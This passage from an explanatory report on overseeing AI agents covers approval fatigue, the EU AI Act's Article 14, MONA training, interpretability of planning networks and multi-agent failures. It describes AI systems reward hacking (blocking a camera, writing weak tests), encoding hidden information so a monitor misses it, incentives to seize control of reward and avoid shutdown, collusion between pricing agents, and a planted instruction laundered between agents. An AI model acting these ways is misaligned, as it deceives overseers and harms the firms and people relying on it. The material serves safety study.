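Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This drop fits what Anthropic calls approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The drop is weaker evidence than the overall figure, because the testers who got through 50 requests may have been less careful from the start.

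These results don't show that firms can replace people with the automated check. In an earlier test, the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond what its user wanted. Anthropic said that someone who already reviews every action carefully might be worse off with the check, and still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

### Automation bias and loss of skill

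A reviewer who reads carefully may still give too much weight to a system's suggestions and accept wrong ones, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In a 2023 experiment, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

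Competence therefore helps but doesn't solve the problem. The firm could ask the clerk to write down a decision before seeing the assistant's recommendation. This should make the clerk's judgement more independent, but it adds minutes to each review.

Skill can also fade when people stop using it. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues covered 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, some before and some after the centres introduced AI assistance for other patients. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study wasn't randomised, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. Similarly, a purchasing clerk who hasn't compared quotes for a year may no longer recognise a bad one.

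### Does agent design make oversight worse?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current agents wear down the abilities that their supervisors need. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. An agent produces plans, explanations and actions faster than a person can review them.
2. The user is trying to get a job done and has to keep approving requests for the agent to continue, so approval becomes a habit.
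3. The agent does more and more of the underlying work, and the user loses both practice and a sense of what is going on.
4. The user is then least able to step in when something rare and serious goes wrong.

The last step is what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make the problem worse. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train on them, an agent may learn to write confident, simplified summaries that tired people approve with little scrutiny. That would be a form of reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the training signal through behaviour its designer did not want.

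There is good evidence that people supervising agents approve actions out of habit. The evidence that supervising agents erodes people's skills over months is weaker, because much of it comes from older kinds of automation, users' own reports, and early research on people who write essays with language models. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a risk but don't show that it has happened.

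One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people results to judge, whereas an agent asks them to authorise steps in a plan already under way. The Claude Code figures suggest that people do adapt, but partly by turning off approvals.

Breaks and shorter shifts help a tired clerk, but they don't prevent loss of skill. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people stay in practice by regularly doing the underlying task without AI. The firm might have its clerks handle one supplier's orders themselves each month.

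The firm could also test its reviews by planting known errors. It might add 20 false invoices to the queue over a few months, with the payment software set to block them whatever the clerk decides. If the clerk catches only three, the firm knows that its approvals offer little protection. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such tests are a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may start focusing on scoring well on them.

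### Setting limits beforehand and inspecting afterwards

Baum and colleagues instead conclude from the workload problem that much of the oversight should happen before and after the agent runs. If people approve every action, they lose the benefit of having an agent, but if they watch only the totals, they notice some harms too late.

Beforehand, the person in charge writes down four kinds of instruction. For the purchasing assistant they might be:

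- Purposes: pay invoices on time and keep costs down.
- Boundaries: pay only approved suppliers, and at most €5,000 at a time.
- Considerations for cases the rules don't settle: stay on good terms with suppliers the firm has used for years.
- Triggers for handing a decision back: ask a clerk whenever a supplier's bank details change.

Afterwards, that person reads the record, looks for patterns and revises the instructions. Only cases that set off a trigger still need approval. If one payment in 20 does, the clerk has two to check each hour, which takes 12 minutes instead of the four hours needed to check every payment. Some people already work this way. A developer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually runs three or four sessions at once, but personally reviews work that affects other teams.

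The boundaries can be enforced outside the model, but the considerations depend on the model's judgement. Baum and colleagues also concede that written instructions and scheduled inspections can end up satisfying a regulator without changing what the agent does. They argue that owners should postpone using a high-risk agent that can't meet the conditions for this kind of oversight.

### Who notices a case the specification missed?

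Baum and colleagues describe how the research leader's agent might decline meetings over a week. Each refusal has a good reason, but most affect students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The leader never wrote down that students matter more than journalists, and notices the omission only by reading the week's refusals together.

The purchasing department could have a harder case. Suppose invoices from small workshops often lack an order number, so they go to the clerk. The assistant records in its notes that these suppliers cause delays, and gradually gives their orders to larger firms. No rule forbids this:

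- The payment software sees nothing wrong, because every order is within the limits.
- No trigger fires, because no single order is unusual.
- The clerk gets fewer requests and may conclude that the system is improving.
- A manager who inspects the log will notice only by comparing orders by size of supplier.
- The workshops notice first, because their orders stop.

The firm should therefore give suppliers a person to call who has the authority to get the instructions changed. Baum and colleagues also want affected people to be able to challenge what an agent does, but note that this takes recognised standing and resources, which an inspection log can't provide.

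Later inspection is enough here, since the firm can resume ordering from the workshops if they are still in business. It is not enough for a large payment to a fraudster. For such losses, the firm needs a default rule requiring human approval for any kind of consequential action the specification doesn't mention. The assistant would then need approval the first time it tried to sign a lease, even though nobody had thought about leases.

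A cap on known totals would not catch a new effect of many permitted actions, such as the workshops' lost orders. Surapani and colleagues identify how to limit accumulated actions as one of the main unsolved problems in authorising agents. The firm can also inspect a sample of the permitted actions.

Moving oversight to before and after the run is therefore sound for actions that the firm can reverse or whose failure it can tolerate. Approval is still worthwhile for other actions if there are few enough for the clerk to read properly. Zhu and Cai suggest letting an agent do more only where evidence shows, among other things, that people can detect its failures and recover from them.

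### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for systems that it classes as high-risk. Under the current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and its setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

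- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

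The article does not require a person to approve every action an agent takes. Baum and colleagues argue that setting limits beforehand and inspecting the results afterwards is compatible with it. That seems right as long as someone can also intervene during the run, because the article calls for a way to stop the system as well as review it.

The article covers evidence and the means to intervene better than it covers time. It sets no minimum number of reviewers or minutes per review. A provider could supply a clear screen, a warning about automation bias and a working stop button, and a customer could still have one clerk review 40 payments an hour. The Act separately requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it gives no figures for these either. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025)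 argues that the law's focus on providers neglects how design and context cause the bias.

These duties do not apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a law firm's summary, calls the postponement the regulation's most consequential change. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and credit scoring. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Systems already in use by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

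An assistant that only orders goods and pays a company's suppliers is probably not high-risk under the Act, so Article 14 would not cover it even after 2027. That could change if the company also used it to screen job applicants.

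## Why do systems that learn to plan pose a separate problem?

So far the firm has changed only what surrounds the model in its purchasing assistant. Suppose it now trains the model too. The assistant runs the purchasing in a simulated copy of the firm, and at the end of each simulated year it gets a higher reward the less the firm has spent. After thousands of such years, it may have learned to choose actions for effects that appear months later, though its tools, its memory and the schedule of checks haven't changed.

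This makes the clerk's job harder. The assistant might order some valves at a poor price from a small workshop to keep it in business, so that Northgate has to keep its own prices down. That could be an excellent plan, but the clerk sees only an overpriced order, which looks the same as a mistake or the first step of a plan that nobody at the firm would want.

### Written plans and learned plans

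Some planners are programs that people can read. A route planner lists the roads, adds up the times and shows the result. A plan-then-execute agent commits to a list of steps, which a program can check before the first one runs. In both cases, somebody can inspect, edit or refuse the plan.

Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error with a numerical reward, need not produce such a list. It adjusts the network's weights so that actions with good results become more likely. If predicting consequences helps, the network may learn to do that internally and output only the next action. An assistant can also plan both in writing and internally. It might write a sensible four-step plan for the clerk but have chosen those steps because of a fifth that it left out.

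An agent's planning horizon is how far ahead it looks when it chooses an action. The textbook chapter *Agent Design Space* calls an agent that looks only one step ahead *greedy* or *myopic*. The planning horizon is different from the autonomy horizon and from METR's time horizon. An agent could run for a month and choose every action for its immediate effect, while another could run for a minute and make one purchase for its return a year later.

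### Decisions that move from the software into the model

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes most of today's agents as a model that learned from text, joined to engineered software that turns the model's text into actions. It calls the boundary between them the "Cartesian cut", after Descartes' division between mind and body. Its main question is which side of the boundary holds the control state, which includes permissions, the rules for when to stop and when to try again, and the format of the memory.

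Suppose the assistant should call a clerk after three failed attempts to pay an invoice. If that rule is a line in the software, an engineer can change the three to a one and know what will happen. If the assistant has learned from experience when to give up, there is no such line. The engineer can retrain or test the model, but can't simply look up the rule.

The paper distinguishes three ways to build a system. Bounded services, such as Scientist AI, leave all actions to people. Cartesian agents, the most common kind today, split decisions between the model and the surrounding software. Integrated agents learn to make most decisions themselves, which may make them more robust in changing environments and less sensitive to prompt wording, but gives people fewer places outside the model to constrain or audit the system.

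According to *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI*, ordinary agents are already moving towards the integrated kind. When developers reward a model for the results of long series of tool calls, the model learns for itself which tool to use, when to stop and how to recover from errors, though the software around it may look unchanged. The paper predicts that this shift will continue unless somebody deliberately resists it. It bases that prediction on how developers now train agents, and doesn't measure how far the shift has gone.

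Strict software can still constrain a model that has learned to plan, because the distinction between types of system concerns how a system runs rather than how its model was trained. A €5,000 cap in the payment software binds a learned planner as firmly as any other model. But the firm can no longer tell from the software how the assistant will behave below that cap. The paper treats outside limits as valuable but no substitute for alignment, because the model increasingly determines how the system responds to those limits, including whether it looks for a way round them.

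### An incentive to take over the reward

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) argues that a sufficiently capable agent with a long planning horizon would have a strong incentive to remove people from control if it got the chance. Interviewing Michael Cohen, the host of the Center for AI Policy's podcast gave the paper's definition of such a "long-term planning agent" as an algorithm designed to produce plans, and to prefer one plan to another when it expects that plan to serve a given goal better over a long time. Cohen's main example was an agent trained with reinforcement learning to collect reward over a long period.

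Cohen gave the premises in the same interview. They come from an earlier paper, *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022):

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do.
2. It acts rationally when it is uncertain, and gathers information when the information is worth the cost.
3. It does not rule out in advance that it could get high reward by interfering with the reward signal.
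4. Experimenting with that signal is not extremely costly.
5. Some course of action open to it would succeed in escaping human control.

To illustrate the third premise, suppose the finance director presses a green button at the end of every month in which costs fell, and each press gives the assistant one point of reward. The assistant can explain its past rewards by supposing either that lower costs earn points or that button presses do. Every month so far fits both explanations. The only way to tell them apart is to press the button in a month when costs rose, which still earns the point. In the 2022 paper's terms, the agent can't separate the message from what the message is about, and no observation can refute the idea that the message was always the goal.

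Some arithmetic shows why the length of the horizon matters. Say that honest work earns the point in 90% of months. Taking over the button uses up one month, in which the assistant earns nothing, and it succeeds with probability *p*. If it succeeds, the assistant gets a point every month from then on. If it fails, the firm shuts the assistant down. Over *T* months the expected rewards are:

honest work: 0.9 × *T*

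taking over the button: *p* × (*T* − 1)

When *p* is 95%, honest work scores higher over 12 months, with 10.8 points against 10.45 for the takeover. Over 24 months the takeover scores higher, with 21.85 points against 21.6, and the two are equal at 19 months. So a longer horizon can create the incentive even if the agent and the button stay the same. But if *p* is only 85%, the takeover never scores higher over any horizon. This is another reason for good containment, which lowers *p*.

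Cohen argues that once an agent controls its own reward, it can still gain, mainly by reducing the chance that anybody ever interrupts it. That chance never reaches zero, so the agent always has some reason to spend more resources on protection. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* extends the same reasoning to an agent that secures its electricity and spare parts by taking control of much of the economy.

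### Why a test may not help

Cohen sees two ways that testing an agent before using it could go wrong. If the test offers a real opportunity to escape control, the agent may take it. If the opportunity is fake, an agent that notices has a reason to behave well until somebody deploys it. The method could work for years, across hundreds of papers, and then fail on the first system that recognises the test.

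Cohen and colleagues therefore propose that governments ban developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and strictly control the resources needed to build them. Cohen would relax the ban once researchers know how to make such agents safe. He accepts that some of these agents would be harmless or even magnificent, and that the ban would block some of the good ones.

### Does the conclusion follow?

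The most doubtful step is the inference that a system trained with reward will pursue reward. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earned points. If the assistant never had a chance to touch the button during training, it was never rewarded for wanting to, and it may only have learned to buy cheaply. Cohen concedes something similar about people, many of whom would refuse to enter a machine that gave them any experience they liked. He replies that reinforcement learning algorithms are designed to produce agents that maximize reward, and that an agent that considers different possibilities for where reward comes from should do better in a complicated world. This makes the third premise plausible for very capable agents, but someone would have to examine a particular network to establish that the premise holds for it.

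A second doubt is whether the argument about reward extends to long-term goals in general. Cohen and colleagues say that all long-term planning agents have an incentive to thwart human control. This resembles an older claim, instrumental convergence, that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, such as resources or staying switched on. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines the leading defences of this claim, including the mathematical ones, and argues that none establishes a version strong enough to show that power-seeking AI threatens humanity.

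*The Veto Variable* (2026), which defends a related incentive, discusses a similar objection by the philosopher Gallow that randomly picked desires would bias an agent's choices in certain directions but wouldn't guarantee any particular choice. The paper argues that it avoids this objection because its argument doesn't depend on how goals are distributed. But it concedes that knowing an incentive's direction without its size isn't enough to make a prediction. The button example also shows this, since the incentive vanished when *p* fell by ten percentage points.

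There is also evidence for Cohen's view. Thornley (2025) discusses two theorems which state that, under conditions that look innocuous, agents will rarely lack a preference about when people shut them down. Suppose the assistant doesn't care whether its run ends today or in a year. Under the theorems' conditions, any improvement to the longer run, even one euro of extra savings, makes the assistant prefer it. Thornley is trying to find a way to build agents to which these theorems don't apply. Although preferring to stay on is still far from resisting shutdown, which may be difficult or use up resources, a very small advantage is enough to create that preference.

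Cohen's point applies to passing tests, because a clean result is weaker evidence the better the agent is at recognising them. Misbehaviour in a test gives developers useful information whatever the agent's abilities. The firm can also test things that don't depend on the assistant's good conduct, such as whether the payment software really refuses to pay out a sixth thousand euros.

The argument therefore justifies caution about one way of training very capable systems, but it doesn't establish how likely a disaster is. In the interview, Cohen described the language models of the time as technically reinforcement learners, but not very strong ones, since most of their ability came from imitating human text. That is less reassuring now, because developers rely much more on rewarding models for results than they did then.

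### Training that looks one step ahead

If long horizons create the problem, developers could shorten them. Cohen has proposed an agent that talks to one person in a sealed room and maximizes only the reward it gets before the door opens. It might predict how its advice would change the world outside, but those changes would come too late to affect its reward. Cohen admits that such an agent would be inconvenient for many uses. For example, a purchasing assistant in a sealed room could not deal with suppliers from hour to hour.

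*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, keeps the short horizon and drops the room. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose each action so as to maximise the expected value of:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the present step, r₂ the reward for the next, and so on. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA replaces this with:

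r₁ + A₁

The new term, A₁, is approval. An overseer, who may be a person or another model, scores how useful the proposed action seems for the rest of the task, looking as far ahead as they like. The agent still learns to take steps that help later, but only those whose value the overseer can recognize beforehand.

The purchasing assistant might first estimate a fair price for valves and then buy some, with a reward for each euro it saves against its own estimate. The overseer's approval score is 8 for an honest estimate of €100 and 7 for an inflated estimate of €130, because €130 looks a little high. The valves cost €95 in either case.

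| | Approval of the estimate | Reward for the "saving" | What ordinary training adds up | What MONA counts at the first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest estimate | 8 | 5 | 13 | 8 |
| Inflated estimate | 7 | 35 | 42 | 7 |

Ordinary training (with γ at 1) favours the inflated estimate by a wide margin, while MONA favours the honest one, even though the overseer never worked out what the inflated figure was for. MONA's main advantage is that it works as long as the first step of a trick looks no better to the overseer than an honest step, whereas most remedies for reward hacking require someone to spot the trick and change the reward.

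Farquhar and colleagues state the result as a theorem about incentives. An agent has a *control incentive* over a quantity if it could score higher by controlling that quantity directly. An ordinary agent has this incentive over present and later states and rewards, while a MONA agent has it only over the present state, reward and approval, because later rewards don't appear in what it maximises.

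The theorem is about the training objective, so it doesn't establish what a network will do once trained. The agent also still has an incentive to influence the approval itself. If the overseer had found the €130 estimate more convincing and scored it 9, MONA would have trained the assistant to inflate its estimates.

Scientist AI's rule that training must never reward the consequences of an answer has a similar purpose. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) also has this purpose, but it excludes particular consequences from the reward instead of all later ones. Designers choose a part of the world that the agent should leave alone, such as people's preferences, and reward the agent only for effects that don't pass through that part. In the firm's case, an assistant could earn reward by finding cheaper valves, but not by persuading the manager to want worse ones.

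### The blocked camera

The clearest test of MONA uses a small grid where an agent's task is to push one box into a hole. A camera monitors the hole, and the game ends when it detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 point for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 points for each step. It can cheat by pushing a box in front of the camera to block its view. The game then continues after the first box goes in, so the agent can score twice.

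If the honest solution takes 5 steps and cheating takes 15, the honest solution earns 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 and cheating earns 2 − 0.15 = 1.85, so ordinary training leads to cheating. Under MONA, blocking the camera earns nothing at that step, and an overseer with the honest solution in mind sees no use in blocking it.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final figures from the DeepMind team's released data, then tries a more realistic overseer.

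| Training | Cheated | Did the job as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The result in the second row is impressive, but "ideal" means that the researchers calculated the approval from a solution they already knew to be honest, and nobody has such a solution for purchasing. In the third row, Heath used two simple programs that had learned from examples. One estimated the chance that a move belonged to an honest run, and the other estimated the chance that it belonged to a cheating run. The approval was the difference between these estimates.

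That agent never cheated, but it hardly ever did anything right. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat, so the zero in the third row is much weaker evidence than the zero in the second. The best run also had only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most settings had only one run. With more training, the agent might have learned to do the job or to cheat. Any overseer a firm could hire would be imperfect, and this result doesn't show whether MONA works with an imperfect overseer.

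Farquhar and colleagues' own experiments on the same board are a little more encouraging. They added random errors to the ideal approval and varied how many steps ahead the agent looked. Even with large errors, the agent did well without cheating at some number of steps. But the larger the errors, the further ahead it had to look to solve the task, and looking further ahead eventually led it to cheat again.

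The researchers also tried MONA on language models. In one test, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote checks for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write checks that were correct but so simple that a poor program could pass them. With MONA, the model got lower scores during training but wrote programs that did better on a separate set of checks. The researchers had told the model to play a bad programmer so that training had something to improve, so the test is good evidence that the effect can occur in language models but weak evidence of how often it would.

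### What MONA does not prevent

MONA removes one source of bad plans, and Farquhar and colleagues are frank about the others.

A system can still use tricks that take a single step, such as flattering the overseer. The definition of a step matters as much here as it does for limits on the number of actions, because if running a script counts as one step, that step could contain a whole trick. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps small enough for the overseer to judge, but admit that this could become a severe constraint for systems far more capable than people.

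The protection also disappears if approval depends on results. In one experiment, the team let a frozen copy of a model finish the task and used its result as the approval score. Multi-step hacking came back because the trained model learned to influence the frozen one. A firm would be tempted to do something similar, such as approving the kinds of orders that saved money last year, which would let real outcomes back into the training.

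An agent may have picked up long-term aims from human text or an earlier stage of training, and MONA would not necessarily remove them.

Finally, MONA reduces performance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, helped by move 37 of their second game, which experts at first took for a blunder. An overseer is unlikely to have approved that move in advance, so MONA would probably never have taught it. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the models of early 2025, both for this reason and because people can still catch most reward hacking in current systems. A firm that competes on purchasing costs has an obvious motive to keep putting it off.

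### Reading a plan inside a network

The other approach is to let the network plan and try to see what it is planning. Researchers have done this for Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes four boxes onto four targets. Doing well requires thinking ahead because the player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and may make the puzzle unsolvable.

The network in these studies learned by trial and error, and nobody gave it a planning procedure. This sets it apart from a system such as MuZero, in which programmers wrote a search procedure that tries out moves in a learned model of the game. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, nevertheless found plans inside it. Their method had three parts:

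1. They trained probes, which are very simple formulas that take numbers from inside the network and predict one fact. For each square of the board, a probe predicted in which direction a box would next leave that square, if one ever did.
2. They drew the predictions on the board as arrows. The arrows usually joined up into routes from boxes to targets, and the network revised a route when it met an obstacle.
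3. They changed the numbers inside the network to represent a different route, and found that they could steer the network along it.

The third part is needed because a probe may find information that the network never uses. A change in behaviour is much better evidence that the numbers are the plan.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, measured how far ahead the plan goes. Their probe predicted the boxes' movements up to 50 steps in advance with over 90% accuracy. Steering was less reliable. Attempts to send a box in a particular direction succeeded 49% of the time, or 82.5% when they counted a success if any one of the alternative directions worked.

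The researchers also noticed that the network walked in circles before making irreversible moves. Its plan changed faster while it circled, and training had evidently taught it to do this to gain time for planning. Someone who saw only its actions would have mistaken the circling for indecision.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then found the parts of the network that store the route. Using these, they could steer the network without a probe, and this worked 86% of the time by the looser count. They also explained roughly how the network builds a route. It extends paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and cuts off those that run into a wall.

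In the 2024 study, researchers pushed the network onto a worse plan and then stopped interfering. In most cases, the network worked out a better plan and followed it. To redirect such a system, someone has to keep intervening or change its goal.

The other detail is that the network scored routes without regard to their length, even though training subtracted 0.1 points for every step. It preferred short routes only because they were the first to connect a box to a target, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two paths. This difference is harmless in Sokoban, but it shows that a network can learn to plan well without representing the reward that trained it, which gives some support to the first objection to Cohen's argument.

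### How far does this carry to language models?

The Sokoban network has 1.29 million parameters, and large language models have many thousands of times as many. It was also unusually convenient to study because each square of the board has its own place in the network, moves go in only four directions, and the researchers could guess what a plan would consist of before they looked. If the purchasing assistant planned to make the firm dependent on one supplier, that plan would not correspond to squares on a board, and nobody would know in advance which probe to train.

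Language models plan internally to some extent. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku, when writing rhyming verse, often picked a word for the end of a line before writing the line. When they suppressed that word, the model wrote a different line to reach a different rhyme. This is the same kind of evidence as in Sokoban, but for planning a few words ahead. Taufeeque and colleagues note that such explanations of language models hold only for the particular prompt studied, and they consider it an open question whether modern agents pursue a goal internally at all.

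### Does written reasoning show the real plan?

Unlike the Sokoban network, many language models write out their reasoning in ordinary sentences before they act, and the firm could have a clerk or another model read it. If that reasoning contained the real plan, a learned planner would be nearly as easy to check as a program that lists its steps.

A model's written reasoning often contains much of the computation behind its answer. A model that works through a long calculation usually needs its written steps to finish. But *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* warns that nothing guarantees the written reasoning matches the computation, and that the text may be a plausible story composed afterward. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, researchers added hints to questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only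 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better or worse.

One of the MONA experiments is more worrying, because the model needed the text it wrote to make its decision. A language model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. Another model read every summary and penalised any mention of nationality.

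After ordinary training, the model almost never triggered the penalty, yet it scored higher than was possible without using nationality. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on the applications, its performance fell sharply. The summaries encoded nationality in a form the monitor didn't detect. With MONA, the model did about as well as it could without nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference.

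The penalty doesn't seem to have caused the concealment. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed it, rewarding the model for mentioning nationality, and the model still used nationality without mentioning it. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. The experiment is small and artificial, with two steps and an overwhelming advantage for cheating. Still, it shows that rewarding a model for results can be enough to make its writing misleading, without any instruction to hide anything.

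If the assistant writes in its reasoning that it will split an order to stay below the approval limit, a clerk should stop the order. If it writes nothing of the kind, the clerk has learned little, and the firm still needs the running total in its payment software. The firm should also avoid penalising bad reasoning during training. Farquhar and colleagues compare that to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, because the plans that survive are the ones the monitor can't detect.

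## Does controlling each agent mean controlling the group?

Suppose the firm replaces its purchasing assistant with several, each with a narrower job and its own tools. It tests every one, and the outside limits on each hold. The firm may still have no limit on what the assistants do together. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, warns that agents could develop harmful behaviour when they interact, even if none has an alignment problem of its own.

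### How two safe permissions combine

One of the new assistants, the price assistant, can read suppliers' confidential quotes but can't contact anyone outside the firm. Another, the mail assistant, can write to suppliers but can't open the quotes. Each restriction makes sense. The firm then gives both assistants a shared folder so that clerks don't have to pass routine information from one assistant to the other.

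On Monday a buyer asks the price assistant to compare valve prices, and it saves the comparison in the folder. On Tuesday another buyer asks the mail assistant to press Northgate for a discount. The disclosure then takes four steps:

1. The price assistant reads a rival's quote of €92.
2. It writes the figure to the folder.
3. The mail assistant finds the figure there.
4. It mentions the figure in an e-mail to Northgate.

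The firm has now revealed a confidential quote, although nobody attacked it and neither assistant exceeded its permissions. A check on either assistant alone covers only two of the four steps. Zhou and Zhang note generally that permission at one boundary does not establish permission at the next, so an assistant allowed to read a document may not be allowed to send it on.

Blocking any one of the four steps prevents the leak. The firm could attach information-flow labels to the files in the folder, so that the mail software rejects text derived from a quote. It could also remove the folder and let the mail assistant ask only yes-or-no questions, such as whether any rival charges less than €100. One answer reveals little, but ten well-chosen questions are enough to find a whole-euro price among 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities. The firm would therefore have to limit the number of questions as well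 as the form of the answers.

The folder can also create a risk in the other direction. If the mail assistant saves suppliers' letters there, an instruction planted in a letter can reach the price assistant, even though that assistant has no access to outside mail.

### Counting the connections

Among *n* agents, the number of possible pairs is:

n(n − 1) / 2

Ten agents form 45 pairs, and 1,200 agents form 719,400. That is 120 times as many agents to test, but almost 16,000 times as many pairs. Some harmful combinations require three agents, and even ten agents form 120 groups of three.

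The formula counts possible connections, but a firm can allow far fewer. If nine assistants may exchange messages only with a tenth, which coordinates them, there are nine channels to check. Any of the nine can still pass information to another, but only through the coordinator. But giving all ten permission to read and write in one shared folder connects all 45 pairs at once, and the person who set it up may have thought of it only as storage.

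### Shared errors, budgets and stop orders

Firms sometimes use several agents to check one another. Suppose three assistants each look up Northgate's account number, each is wrong 5% of the time, and the firm goes with the majority. If their errors are independent, at least two of them are wrong in only 0.7% of cases. But if all three rely on the same note in the shared folder, and that note is wrong 5% of the time, they are all wrong in 5% of cases, so the vote looks like a check but is no more accurate than a single assistant.

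Limits can also fail when agents share them. If €5,000 remains in the monthly budget and two assistants check it at the same moment, each may find enough money for a €4,000 payment, and the firm spends €8,000. One system that Zhou and Zhang survey keeps a history and a budget to reject forbidden combinations of actions. However, its guarantee for combined agents assumes that the software decides on one action at a time. The payment software therefore has to reserve the first €4,000 before it considers the second request.

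Stopping one agent may not stop the work it has handed out. Zhou and Zhang note that a delegated agent can carry on after the agent that assigned the job changes its plan. If the finance director halts the coordinator, three helpers may keep placing orders. Withdrawing permissions has a similar problem. Another system in their survey lets a shared agent keep its access while at least one independent line of authorisation remains valid. This suits a helper that serves two departments, but a manager who cancels one line may wrongly believe the helper has lost its access.

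Responsibility also becomes harder to assign. The people in charge of the price assistant and the mail assistant can each show that their assistant followed its rules. The technician who created the folder may never have heard of the quotes. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) criticises research on AI in buildings and cities for focusing on making each agent safe, when the outcomes people care about depend on all the agents together.

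Good records would help the firm reconstruct what happened. Srinivasan (2026), writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, describes emerging standards for tracing actions and tool calls through a chain of agents, which courts would need to decide who is liable. But such a trace comes after the event and gives the reviewer more work. If the firm gives each assistant's log to a different clerk, no clerk will see all four steps of the leak.

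### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways in which groups of agents fail. The purchasing department could meet all of them:

- *Miscoordination* is a failure to cooperate among agents that want the same thing. Two assistants both notice that valves are running low, both reorder, and the firm ends up with twice as many as it needs.
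- *Conflict* is a failure to cooperate among agents with different aims. The firm's assistant and Northgate's each hold out for a better price until the firm's production line stops.
- *Collusion* is cooperation that people don't want. The pricing agents of several valve makers learn that all of them earn more when none of them cuts its prices.

A shared record of open orders would prevent the double order, and a deadline after which a person takes over would limit the deadlock. Collusion is the hardest problem for the firm to deal with, because the agents belong to other companies and the firm has no authority to stop or redirect them.

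Collusion also shows why testing one agent at a time can miss the problem. In Germany's petrol market, one of Hammond and colleagues' case studies, Stephanie Assad and other economists found that where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both used pricing software. Margins did not rise at stations without a local competitor. An inspector who tested the software at a single station would probably have found nothing wrong with it. The evidence is indirect, because the economists had to infer from price patterns which stations used the software.

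### Protected agents in an unprotected group

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest recent evidence that protecting each agent may not protect the group. It studies groups in which a coordinating agent gives jobs to specialised agents. Every agent ran CaMeL, which follows the dual-model pattern of keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans.

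In the demonstration, a user asks the coordinator to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. One agent reads the applications from a database, and another sends messages. The database also contains a planted instruction to send the same information to an outsider. The database agent and the coordinator both keep to their plans. But the coordinator's request to the messaging agent includes the summary, which contains the planted instruction. The messaging agent treats the whole request as coming from its user, so its planning model reads the instruction and adds an e-mail to the outsider.

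Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted by crossing from one agent to another. They also prove that the problem is general in groups arranged as a hierarchy. Take any agent with a tool that returns untrusted text:

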